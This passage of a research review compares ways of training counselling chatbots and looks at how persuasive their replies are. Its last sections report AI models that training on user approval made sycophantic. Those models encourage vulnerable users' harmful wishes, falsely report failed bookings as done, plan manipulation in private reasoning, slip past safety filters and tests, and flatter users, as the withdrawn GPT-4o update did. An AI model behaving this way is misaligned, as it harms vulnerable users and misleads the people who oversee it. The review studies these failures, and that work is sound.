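Qwen3 changed mainly by pushing less, so it matters whether the AI judge could distinguish persistence from pushiness. Three coders, each with two years of counselling training, found this hard. They scored 96 replies, and their average agreement was 0.42 on attunement but only 0.13 on persistence. One coder gave pushy replies high persistence scores, while the other two agreed with each other fairly well (0.65). If the judge made the same mistake as that coder, it would have counted some of Qwen3's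 reduced pushing as a loss of persistence. This can't fully explain the loss, because Llama lost just as much persistence while hardly changing its use of directive phrases. The coders also compared pairs of replies, and their majority chose the same winner as the judge in 76% of the decided comparisons on persistence and 71% on attunement.

All of these judgements are about single replies. A counsellor who doesn't pursue a remark about beer may be building trust so they can return to it ten minutes later, but scoring that reply alone can't show whether they are doing this or have given up.

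### Did preference optimisation cause the loss?

Chen and colleagues argue that it did, because a prompt produced attunement with less loss of persistence. They added one sentence to Qwen3's instructions, telling it to roll with resistance and honour the client's autonomy while keeping the session's direction open. Without any training, its attunement win rate rose to 0.81, compared with 0.61 for DPO. Its persistence win rate was 0.45, not significantly below parity.

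This shows that a counsellor can become much more attuned without a large loss of persistence, though the prompt may still have reduced persistence somewhat. The margin of error for persistence with the prompt runs from 0.37 to 0.53, which includes DPO's 0.40. The comparison also favours the prompt, because its instructions mention both attunement and direction, while the preference pairs punished only confrontation.

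The SFT result is a bigger problem for the argument. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on the good replies alone, persistence fell to 0.35, at least as far as it had with DPO, while attunement stayed at 0.52. They write that SFT "does not reproduce the trade-off", which is true in the sense that attunement did not rise as persistence fell. But persistence fell without any preference optimisation, so DPO cannot be the only cause of the drop.

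The good replies themselves are a more likely cause. On the same persistence scale, real counsellors in AnnoMI's high-quality sessions averaged 1.66 when answering sustain talk, and those in the low-quality sessions averaged 1.95. Good counsellors often just reflect what the client said. The researchers chose training examples that scored well on both scales, but a score of 2 was enough. They also told the model that wrote the synthetic examples not to force a question into every reply. One preferred reply, which scores 2 for persistence, tells a client who loves their morning coffee that the coffee is about more than caffeine, and stops there. Qwen3, which already averaged 2.92, would probably become less persistent by imitating replies like that.

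The same explanation could apply to DPO. When the rejected reply confronts the client, it will often be more persistent than the preferred one, so training moves the model away from persistence as well as from arguing. The same preferred replies need not do any harm when paired with rejected replies that capitulate, because the preferred reply is then always the more persistent one. Chen and colleagues could test this by keeping only the pairs in which the preferred reply is at least as persistent as the rejected one.

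Another possibility is likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues described. If training made the preferred replies less likely along with the confrontational ones, the lost probability had to go to other replies, perhaps including bland agreement. Tracking the probability of the preferred replies during training would show whether this happened.

SFT on one quality has also done damage outside counselling. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content, and fine-tuned five models on them. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. Two models fine-tuned on cold versions of the replies did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the rise.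 Asking for warmth in a prompt did less damage, and less consistently. These tests measured accuracy, not persistence with a client's goal, but they make it less likely that only preference optimisation causes such damage.

### Patients who put empathy first

Beikzadeh and colleagues began by surveying 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years, 124 of them students at UCLA and the rest recruited online. Participants ranked five qualities in a therapist: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, respect for autonomy, and support for self-motivated change, which comes from motivational interviewing. Empathy was ranked first by 62.7%. When participants rated each quality separately, the averages were almost the same, from 4.16 to 4.35 out of 5. Most participants seem to have wanted all five and slightly preferred empathy when they had to choose.

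The survey's list did not include safety, so the results cannot show that patients would give up any safety for more empathy. The researchers added safety as a sixth criterion because clinical practice requires it, and defined it to include preventing harm, recognising crises and staying within the limits of one's competence.

Beikzadeh and colleagues created written profiles, or personas, of 150 of the people surveyed, covering demographics, diagnosis, attitudes to technology and therapeutic preferences. The base model, Mistral-7B, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from Reddit mental health forums. GPT-5, rather than the people surveyed, then ranked each post's replies on each criterion, playing 50 different personas. The replies with the best and worst combined rankings became the preference pair for that criterion. Because Mistral wrote the replies, they were on-policy, unlike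 Chen and colleagues' scripted ones.

These labels measure something between the quality of a reply and the patient's approval of it. Empathy is a professional criterion, but here GPT-5 judged it by imagining how a particular patient would see the reply. It judged safety the same way, though a person in crisis may not be the best judge of whether a reply has missed the signs of a crisis.

Seven models each answered 600 new posts, and GPT-5 judged the answers as 50 personas it had not used for labelling. The table gives the share of comparisons that each of five models won, averaged over all its opponents.

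| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Multi-objective DPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint-loss DPO | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Two DPO models merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| SFT on the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

The other two, GPT-4o and Mistral without further training, ranked last on safety. By this measure, DPO on empathy alone made Mistral somewhat safer, but much less so than training that included safety. In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, persistence fell below its starting level. Empathy may make replies safer, or GPT-5, playing a patient, may have judged them safer only because of their caring tone.

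The 16-point drop in empathy is also less serious than it looks. With six opponents, a model that lost every comparison with the empathy-only model and won all the others would score 83%. At 77.6%, the multi-objective model was still clearly more empathetic than every model except the empathy-only one.

### How multi-objective DPO includes safety

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective DPO, which trains one model on several criteria at once. A developer gives each criterion a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For empathy and safety, the goal is to maximise $w_e r_e + w_s r_s$, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, where $r_e$ and $r_s$ are a reply's rewards for empathy and safety.

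In ordinary DPO, the gap between two replies' implicit rewards, $\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$, stands for the gap in the reward that labellers care about. Here it stands for the gap in the weighted sum. The preference pairs, however, record only which reply was more empathetic. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the gap that is due to safety and divide by the empathy weight, which leaves the gap in empathy alone:

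$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)-w_s m}{w_e}\right)\right]$$

$$m = r_s(x,y_w) - r_s(x,y_l)$$

The margin is $w_s m / w_e$. A separate reward model, trained on the safety pairs, supplies the two safety scores. If the more empathetic reply is also safer, $m$ is positive, and the model must favour that reply more strongly to reach the same loss. If it is less safe, $m$ is negative, and a weaker preference is enough. With more than two criteria, the margin adds up the weighted differences on every criterion except empathy.

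Suppose 60% of labellers find one reply more empathetic than another, which implies an empathy gap of 0.405, but the safety model scores that reply one point lower. With equal weights, the gap in the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.405 − 0.5 × 1, or about −0.30. The best model therefore favours the safer reply, although most labellers found it less empathetic. If the reference model gives both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the best model gives the safer reply about 20 times as often as the other.

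That calculation relies on labellers disagreeing. Beikzadeh and colleagues combined their 50 personas' rankings into a single winner for each criterion and post, so the training pairs show no disagreement. The loss therefore keeps falling as the more empathetic reply becomes more likely, however unsafe it is. The margin changes only how strongly each pair affects training. At the start, a pair with no margin has a weight of 0.5. With equal weights for the two criteria, this becomes 0.73 if the more empathetic reply is one point safer and 0.27 if it is one point less safe. Over thousands of pairs, the model can still learn to prefer the kind of empathy that comes with safety, but each pair with a warm and dangerous winner makes that reply more likely.

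In the loss that Beikzadeh and colleagues use, as with PsyCoPref's averaged scores, enough empathy can make up for any shortfall in safety. They write that safety must remain "a hard constraint", and that including it in the reward ensures that models cannot please patients by compromising it, but their loss does not ensure this. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) calls this kind of trade-off constraint neglect. For example, a reply that scores 2 above average on one criterion and 2 below on another has the same mean score as a reply that is average on both.

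Montero and colleagues replace the average with a soft minimum, which gives most weight to a reply's weakest scores. At one setting, the lopsided reply would score −1.3 and the ordinary one 0. The method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 0.207 to 0.254. They used a relative of GRPO, not DPO, and they warn that a soft minimum may amplify errors in an unreliable criterion. Safety could be such a criterion in counselling, because experts often disagree about it.

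### When six criteria share the training

In a second experiment, Beikzadeh and colleagues trained Mistral on all five of the patients' criteria plus safety. GPT-5's personas preferred its replies to those of the original Mistral almost every time. But it won only about 54% of the safety comparisons, which was not a significant difference. The earlier model, trained on empathy and safety alone, had won 69.8% of its safety comparisons with the original.

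Beikzadeh and colleagues explain that adding objectives weakens the training pressure on each one. With equal weights, going from two objectives to six would cut safety's share from a half to a sixth. The criteria also overlap, and the researchers dropped active listening from one version because its preference pairs were so similar to the others. Training on empathy, rapport and active listening as separate goals may in effect count warmth three times and safety once. A developer could avoid this by fixing safety's weight before adding other objectives.

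Six licensed clinicians compared the six-criterion model with the original on 100 posts. Their majority votes favoured the trained model on every criterion, though by less on safety than on empathy. Their agreement with one another was mostly weak, at 0.184 on safety and 0.048 on overall preference, where 0 is the level expected by chance. With ties excluded, GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority on overall preference 70.3% of the time, but it chose the trained model in every one of those cases, so the match is weak evidence that it can recognise a bad reply from a trained model.

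The clinicians did not compare the empathy-only model with the multi-objective one. The evidence that safety lags when training rewards only empathy therefore comes entirely from the judgements of GPT-5, which also produced the training labels.

### Do two-sided labels escape the trade-off?

Chen and colleagues conclude that counsellor training needs a signal against both confrontation and capitulation, but their own attempt to provide one did not work. When half of the rejected replies confronted the client and half capitulated, Qwen3 scored 0.42 on persistence and 0.58 on attunement, between its scores when training punished only one fault. Persistence fell at each of five steps as they raised the share of confrontational replies among those rejected from none to all, and no mixture raised attunement without lowering persistence.

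This was a weak test of the idea, because Qwen3 rarely capitulated before training and so had little to learn from the half of the pairs in which the rejected reply capitulated. The labels in that half may also have been less reliable. Another AI model reviewed 20 of the pairs and favoured the rejected reply in four. In all four, the rejected reply capitulated and the reply labelled as preferred was terse.

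A fairer test, which neither team tried, would use iterative DPO. Developers would first train against confrontation, then sample new replies from the less confrontational model. These would now include replies like "good point", which labellers could reject in a second round.

Beikzadeh and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Mistral improved on both empathy and safety when trained with labels for both, though it gained less empathy than it could have from empathy training alone. This trade-off would be expected from Zhou and colleagues' method, in which changing the weights moves a model along a Pareto front, a set of models that cannot improve on one criterion without losing on another. Mistral began well short of that front, so it had room to gain on both. Qwen3 was already close to the top of the persistence scale, so almost any change to its replies could only lower its score.

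Two-sided labels can therefore help a model that is weak on both qualities, but neither study shows that they can produce a counsellor as warm as the warmest model and as persistent or safe as the best. Developers can at least avoid training away a strength by accident if they score every reply on each quality separately and discard any pair in which the preferred reply is worse on a quality that matters. For the beer drinker, labellers would then reject both the lecture and the "good point" reply, and prefer one that keeps the five or six beers under discussion without arguing about them.

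## What does preference optimisation add to supervised fine-tuning or a good prompt?

Preference labels are expensive, and a developer who already has good example replies may not need them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested successive training stages on human readers and found that preference optimisation added nothing detectable to SFT. Preference optimisation usually does better when AI judges do the scoring. But some of those gains look large only because SFT had made the model worse, and a good prompt sometimes achieves as much.

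### Three training stages, tested on readers

Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first on text from conspiracy websites and then on arguments from a persuasion dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Finally, they trained it with IPO, the relative of DPO that stops at a fixed margin, on preference pairs from the same dataset. Each pair contained two arguments for the same claim, and the preferred argument was the one that had persuaded its readers more, so these were outcome labels.

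The researchers randomly divided 835 American adults into five groups. For each of ten political issues, participants rated their agreement with a statement, such as that the penny should stay in circulation, read a text about it for at least 45 seconds, and rated their agreement again. Four groups read arguments tailored to each reader's background, politics and values, written either by GPT-4 or by the model at one of its three stages. The fifth group read only the statement.

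| Text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Bare statement | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same model after persuasive SFT | 0.178 |
| The same model after IPO | 0.185 |

Dalmiere and colleagues compared groups using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Persuasive SFT raised the average change by about 0.076, and individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.25, so d was 0.30. If the scores followed bell curves, a random reader of the SFT model's texts would have moved further than a random reader of the conspiracy model's texts 58% of the time. For IPO against SFT, d was 0.03, which corresponds to 51%. GPT-4 did not differ from the bare statement (d = −0.01).

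The comparison was too small to show whether IPO helped. With about 175 readers in each group, the margin of error for d runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so IPO could have made the texts slightly less persuasive or added as much as three quarters of the gain from SFT.

The effect of training also depended on readers' initial views. SFT gained 0.146 over the conspiracy stage among readers who started with little agreement, 0.075 among those in the middle and only 0.019 among those who already agreed, perhaps because this last group had little room to move. The IPO figures are hard to believe because they put IPO 0.121 below SFT for readers in the middle, although IPO's overall average was slightly higher. The gap between SFT and the bare statement is about that size, so the published comparison may be mislabelled. We therefore can't tell whether IPO helped with readers who disagreed, who are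 the most like a resistant client.

### Was this a fair test of the preference stage?

Several details of the study suggest that IPO could have done better. SFT had already used the same modest dataset, so the model may have had little left to learn from the pairs. Dalmiere and colleagues also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) at least ten times smaller for IPO than for persuasive SFT. When they chose between versions of each model, they had an AI judge label sample texts as coherent or gibberish, with instructions to ignore rhetoric. A version that IPO had barely changed could pass this test as easily as a more persuasive one.

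The SFT result also needs caution because the gain of 0.30 is over a model trained to write like a conspiracy website, and an ordinary chat model might have gained less. All the texts were single arguments, so the test can't measure how well a model decides when to ask, wait or suggest a plan, as a counsellor must.

The most surprising result is that GPT-4's tailored arguments did no better than one sentence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a 200-word message from the related model GPT-4o moved British adults by about seven points on a 100-point scale. This difference raises doubts about how well the GPT-4 experiment could detect persuasion.

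Hackenburg and colleagues also tested two training methods separately, in live political conversations, and found nearly the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning two Llama models on 9,270 persuasive conversations added an insignificant 0.26 points of attitude change. They also trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's view. The Llama models then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points, whether or not the model had been through SFT.

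Choosing among replies in this way uses the same kind of information as DPO but leaves the language model unchanged. The choices were between replies that the model had just written for that person, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues' pairs contained arguments from an existing dataset. The difference fits the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that training on fresh replies beat ordinary DPO.

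A prompt did about as well as the reward model. Across the three experiments, telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling them just to be persuasive. (A later section looks at how accurate those facts were.)

### How far can SFT go on its own?

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used SFT with no preference stage. GPT-4 rewrote 2,000 Chinese counselling conversations in MI style, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on the rewritten versions. Two researchers then played clients in ten conversations with each model. Two graduate students used the MITI to score these conversations and 30 AnnoMI sessions translated into Chinese, without being told which were which.

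| Measure | The three SFT models | AnnoMI sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of change talk and sustain talk (1–5) | 3.94–4.00 | 3.92 |
| Partnership and empathy (1–5) | 3.61–4.00 | 3.95 |
| Share of reflections that were complex | 24–31% | 37% |
| Reflections per question | 1.11–1.27 | 1.44 |
| Acts coded as Persuade, per conversation | 2.3–3.8 | 1.6 |

The overall scores are close, but the models persuaded more often than the last row suggests, because their conversations averaged 17 to 19 exchanges, while the AnnoMI sessions averaged 58. Even with their longer replies, the models persuaded two to four times as often per word as the therapists in AnnoMI.

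The human sessions were also easier to match than they sound, because some AnnoMI sessions demonstrate bad counselling. A random sample of 30 would contain about five of these. The students never scored the original models, which Hu and colleagues evaluated only by how closely their wording matched GPT-4's rewritten conversations. The match improved a lot after SFT, but this mainly shows that the models had learned to write like GPT-4. A good prompt might have produced similar MITI scores.

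Preference training looks well suited to fixing the shortage of complex reflections. Suppose the beer drinker says he had five or six beers over the whole evening. A simple reflection would be "You spread them out." A complex one might be "You've been pacing yourself, and it's frustrating when people only count the beers." A preference pair can mark the complex reflection as better than the simple one, which SFT cannot do. Hu and colleagues recommend adding expert feedback or human preferences but have not yet tried it.

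### More soothing, less informative

Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, tried DPO after SFT on a very small model (1 billion parameters). They had language models rewrite doctors' answers, which are often brief, in real online exchanges with patients. They first fine-tuned their model on empathetic rewrites. For the next stage, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the exchanges to make the patients sound frightened, frustrated or distrustful and the doctors more soothing. They then trained the model on these exchanges with either more SFT or DPO, using the soothing answer as DPO's preferred response and the doctor's original answer as the rejected one.

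An AI model trained to recognise emotion scored the replies for empathy, comfort and reassurance. Tsai and Chen checked medical content with BLEU-1, which measures how many of a reply's words also appear in a reference answer, here the soothing rewrite.

| Version | Average emotion score | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 17.6 |
| Original model with a prompt | 0.64 | 17.5 |
| SFT on empathetic replies | 0.65 | 19.8 |
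| Then more SFT, on soothing replies | 0.63 | 44.6 |
| Then DPO instead, on soothing replies | 0.65 | 26.7 |

DPO's replies scored slightly higher for soothing than those from a second round of SFT, but no higher than those from the model it started from, and only 0.01 higher than those from the prompt. The BLEU-1 scores suggest that DPO's replies also conveyed much less of the reference answer. The actual loss is probably smaller, because SFT trains a model to word its answers like the references, and a reply can give the same advice in different words.

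The sample replies are more worrying. One patient has burning pain in the feet and asks whether the nerve damage can be tested or reversed. The SFT model suggests a possible cause, a neurologist and a spinal scan. The DPO model offers an appointment, unnamed treatments and a good deal of support. Another patient fears HIV after a condom broke but has tested negative several times in three months. The DPO model says it will prescribe antiretroviral drugs and tells the patient how proud it is of them. (The SFT model's reply to this patient also contains a false statement about HIV, so neither version is safe to use.)

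The design of the pairs could explain some of this. The rejected reply was always a real doctor's answer, so training pushed the model away from the way doctors write. Tsai and Chen suggest instead that the model could learn little about medicine from DPO because both replies in a pair already contained the medical facts. Either way, training rewarded what set the preferred reply apart from the rejected one, which was mostly reassurance.

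### A different second stage: GRPO

The main alternative to DPO after SFT is GRPO, which scores a group of the model's own replies and reinforces the better ones. *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model that writes a private note before each reply to the client. The note covers what the client believes, wants, intends and feels, how far the client trusts the counsellor, and which MI technique to use. A larger general model then uses the note to write the reply.

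Real counsellors don't leave such notes, so Yang and colleagues had a language model reconstruct them from what counsellors said in the good AnnoMI sessions. They kept a note if it helped GPT-4o write a reply closer to the counsellor's own, which left 31,444 notes for 2,322 replies. After SFT on these notes, GRPO rewarded the model for covering every part of the assessment, agreeing with the reconstructed notes, and reasoning in a way that a general reward model rated highly. These rewards all concern the quality of the reasoning, so GRPO did not reward the model for pleasing or persuading the client.

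GPT-4o then played clients and scored the sessions on the four overall MITI scales. For the results in the table, GPT-4o also wrote the counsellor's replies. CAMI is an earlier system that uses several prompts for each reply and involves no training.

| Counsellor | Average MITI score | Reflections per question | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a basic prompt | 2.67 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
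| With notes after SFT | 3.07 | 1.11 | – |
| With notes after SFT and GRPO | 3.12 | 1.17 | 4.8 |
| CAMI | 3.13 | 0.76 | 32.8 |
| Human counsellors, good sessions | 4.02 | 1.28 | – |

SFT produced almost 90% of the improvement in MITI score over the basic prompt. GRPO added only 0.05, but this gain also appeared when Llama wrote the replies. GRPO reduced the share of complex reflections from 74% to 63%, closer to the human counsellors' 51%. Even before GRPO, these systems did not have the shortage of complex reflections that Hu and colleagues found, although here a classifier counted the reflections instead of trained raters.

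CAMI scored as well as the trained system with prompts alone. It also motivated 53% of the simulated clients to change, compared with 47% for the trained system, and human experts rated the two systems' sessions about equally. The trained system was faster. It would reply in about five seconds, while CAMI would take 33, or about 20 if it ran some of its steps in parallel. The experts did not compare the SFT and GRPO versions, so the evidence for GRPO's own contribution comes from automated scoring.

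### When SFT makes a model worse

Preference training looks most impressive when compared with SFT models that perform worse than the chat models they came from. Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, trained a small Llama model in acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of CBT that helps people relate differently to difficult thoughts instead of trying to remove them. One version used SFT on 50 synthetic transcripts, and another used ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in a single stage. An AI judge scored simulated sessions for fidelity to the therapy, giving averages of 29.5 for ORPO, 22.1 for SFT and 26.3 for the original model. ORPO beat SFT by 7.4 points, but more than half of that gap came from the 4.2 points the model lost through SFT. Tahir suspects that with so few examples the model learned their surface wording instead of the therapy's approach.

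*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) reports a similar contrast in helping people reinterpret setbacks. SFT on the preferred replies raised an AI judge's score for coping from 3.51 to 3.66, and DPO raised it to 4.21. SFT also made the replies less coherent than before training, while DPO made them slightly more coherent. Both methods used the same training settings, which may have suited DPO better.

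SFT can be useful preparation for later training even if it makes the model worse at first. In *Empathy-R1* (2025), SFT alone lowered every score of a model for mental health support, because forcing replies into a fixed reasoning format made them rigid. GRPO alone improved the model, but training was unstable. SFT followed by GRPO gave the best results.

### The results side by side

The table adds one result from each main study in earlier sections. The scales differ, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared across rows.

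| Study | Starting model | Preference method | Kind of label | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Llama 8B after SFT | IPO | Outcome | Human readers | d = 0.03 over SFT |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Llama 8B and 405B, with and without persuasive SFT | Reward model picks replies | Outcome | People in conversation | 2.32 points over no selection |
| Wang and colleagues (ChatThero) | Qwen 7B after SFT | DPO | Quality | GPT-4o, with simulated clients | Success after 26% of turns; SFT 48%, prompted GPT-4o 54% |
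| Tsai and Chen | Llama 1B after SFT | DPO | Quality (soothing tone only) | AI emotion scorer | 0.65; more SFT 0.63, prompt 0.64 |
| Yang and colleagues (MIThinker) | Llama 3B after SFT | GRPO | Quality | GPT-4o, with simulated clients | 3.12; SFT 3.07, CAMI's prompts 3.13 |
| Tahir | Llama 3B chat model | ORPO, in one stage | Quality | AI judge, with simulated clients | 29.5; SFT 22.1, untrained 26.3 |
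| Chen and colleagues | Qwen 8B chat model | DPO | Quality (no confrontation) | AI judge | Attunement win rate 0.61; prompt 0.81 |
| Zhang and colleagues (PsyCoPref) | Llama 8B chat model | DPO | Quality | GPT-4o | Won 49% against GPT-4o; 18.5% before training |
| Beikzadeh and colleagues | Mistral 7B chat model | DPO | Quality (empathy only) | GPT-5 as patients | Won 94% on empathy; SFT 21% |

ChatThero is the only counselling model in the table with a large gain from DPO on top of SFT, and the gain was in how quickly simulated clients committed to change. The other large gains from DPO were in chat models that had not first been trained to counsel through SFT. Training on preference pairs can therefore improve a model a good deal, but SFT might have produced some of the same improvement.

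### When does the second stage earn its cost?

Developers should try a prompt first, because it takes almost no effort. Chen and colleagues beat DPO on attunement by adding just one sentence to the prompt. Training makes more sense when the prompts that work are too slow, as with CAMI, or when a clinic wants a small model to run on its own computers. SFT is then the natural starting point, provided that developers compare the SFT model with both the untrained model and the final one.

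Preference optimisation can help if the SFT model already writes excellent replies some of the time. Developers can check this before paying for thousands of labels. They could sample a dozen replies to each of a few hundred client statements, have clinicians pick the best reply to each, and ask other clinicians to compare each winner with a randomly chosen reply. If the winners are hardly better, DPO has little to learn. Hackenburg and colleagues saw something like this with leading commercial models, where choosing among replies added only 0.63 points. They suggest that those models' replies were too alike to offer much choice.

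Even if the preferred responses are clearly better, each pair has to differ in the quality that training is meant to improve. For Hu and colleagues' models, that would mean preferring a complex reflection to a simple one that is equally accurate and equally focused on change. The developers should then compare the trained model with the SFT model given one extra instruction, to guess at the feeling behind what the client said. If the instruction works as well, they didn't need the preference pairs.

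## Does training on users' approval make a counsellor sycophantic?

Training on users' approval can make a counsellor sycophantic. In one set of simulations, a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs, while giving sensible advice to almost everyone else. But sycophancy also appears without training on approval, and models instructed to stop agreeing with people often become cold.

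### How a small preference grows

The early evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who analysed preference labels published by Anthropic. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

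Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove how training can magnify such a preference. They study RLHF, which has the same optimal policy as DPO: training multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Divide the possible replies into those that agree with a user's false belief and those that correct it. Their result then amounts to

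$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}$$

where $M$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over replies of each kind, weighted by how often the reference model writes them. Agreement becomes more common whenever $M_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger.

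The earlier 60:40 split is the simplest case, with one reply of each kind. When there are several replies of each kind, a few very appealing ones can matter more than the average. Suppose the SFT model agrees with the user half of the time. For nine in ten of its agreeing replies, labellers prefer a correction by 73% to 27%. The other tenth are unusually well written, and labellers prefer them to the correction by the same margin. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy agrees slightly less than the SFT model, 46% of the time. At β = 0.1, it agrees more than 99.9% of the time, almost always with a well-written reply.

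A good SFT stage still offers some protection. With a 60:40 preference split and a β of 0.1, a model that initially validated users in 0.1% of its replies would end up doing so in only about 5%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement higher than correction, using factual questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the best-scoring reply from larger and larger samples, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less honest.

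Training on users' approval may produce more sycophancy than training on labels from independent raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, because someone with a misconception tends to favour the reply that shares it. They have not tested this conjecture. It would apply to a thumbs up from a user, such as the beer drinker who thinks pace matters more than the total, because he would be rating replies to his own remark.

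They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. The correction needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and they warn that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement. This would be a constant problem in counselling, because a reflection such as "You spread them out" repeats the client's view without endorsing it.

### A therapist trained on thumbs up

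Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chat model directly on approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its maker had already trained to be safe, and used KTO, a method that trains on single replies marked good or bad. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that those users had rated especially well or badly. They then used the updated model in the next round. A copy of Llama supplied most of the ratings.

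In the therapy setting, a simulated user describes a problem and a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone. The model writes one reply, and the user approves if it supports the wish. At first the model nearly always gave sound advice. Within a few rounds of training, it left out the harmful consequences and encouraged the user, sometimes with tips for acting on the wish.

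Every user in this first version rewarded encouragement, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to provide it. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and rewarded appropriate advice. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage them and behaved well with the rest. When two users differed only in these traits, it encouraged the exploitable one and gave the other appropriate advice.

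A 98% majority offers no protection because the model can give different users different replies. KTO, like DPO, changes the probability of a reply given the conversation, and the conversation contains clues about the user. Approval from dependent users makes encouragement more likely mainly in conversations that resemble theirs. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the hint "gullible", so the model does not need such a label. A real client might give a clue by writing "you're the only one I can talk to".

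Training on approval also led the model to deceive users. In another setting, the model tries to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool fails with an error the user cannot see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In a third setting, where users were unsure whether to try something harmful such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. Both behaviours count as manipulation under the definitions used earlier, and both came from rewarding only user satisfaction.

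Williams and colleagues also had a therapy model write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified encouragement as good for the user, and it often included a plan to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, but a developer who checked it for bad intent would often have found what looked like concern for the client.

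### Tests that missed the problem

The trained models did not score much worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and there was no difference when only 2% of users in training were exploitable. The tests use general questions, which rarely contain the clues that trigger the harmful replies. To catch this behaviour, a developer has to test the model on conversations like those in its training, including conversations with its most vulnerable users.

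The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix general safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy model remained about as harmful with exploitable users. Its test scores improved, however, so the safeguard mostly made the model look safer.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as an AI judge to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the judge detected most of the bad replies, yet the model could still learn to encourage users from borderline replies that had passed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This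 was harder for the judge to identify as a problem.

### How far do the simulations carry over?

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so their results show what approval training can do if some clients reward harmful replies, but not how many real clients would. They argue that a small minority plausibly would, and the 2% result means even that could be enough. Direct evidence will be hard to get because running the same experiment on people struggling with drugs would be unethical.

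The experiment also used KTO rather than DPO and did not begin with SFT on counselling replies. The researchers attribute the problem to the feedback, so they expect other training methods to give similar results, as one did in a preliminary trial. They saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026. The researchers predict that stronger optimisation will make manipulation more effective, which is plausible but goes beyond what they tested. When they tried to train over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, so it is unclear what a model would learn from approval over a whole course of therapy.

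### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A less extreme case involved real users. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

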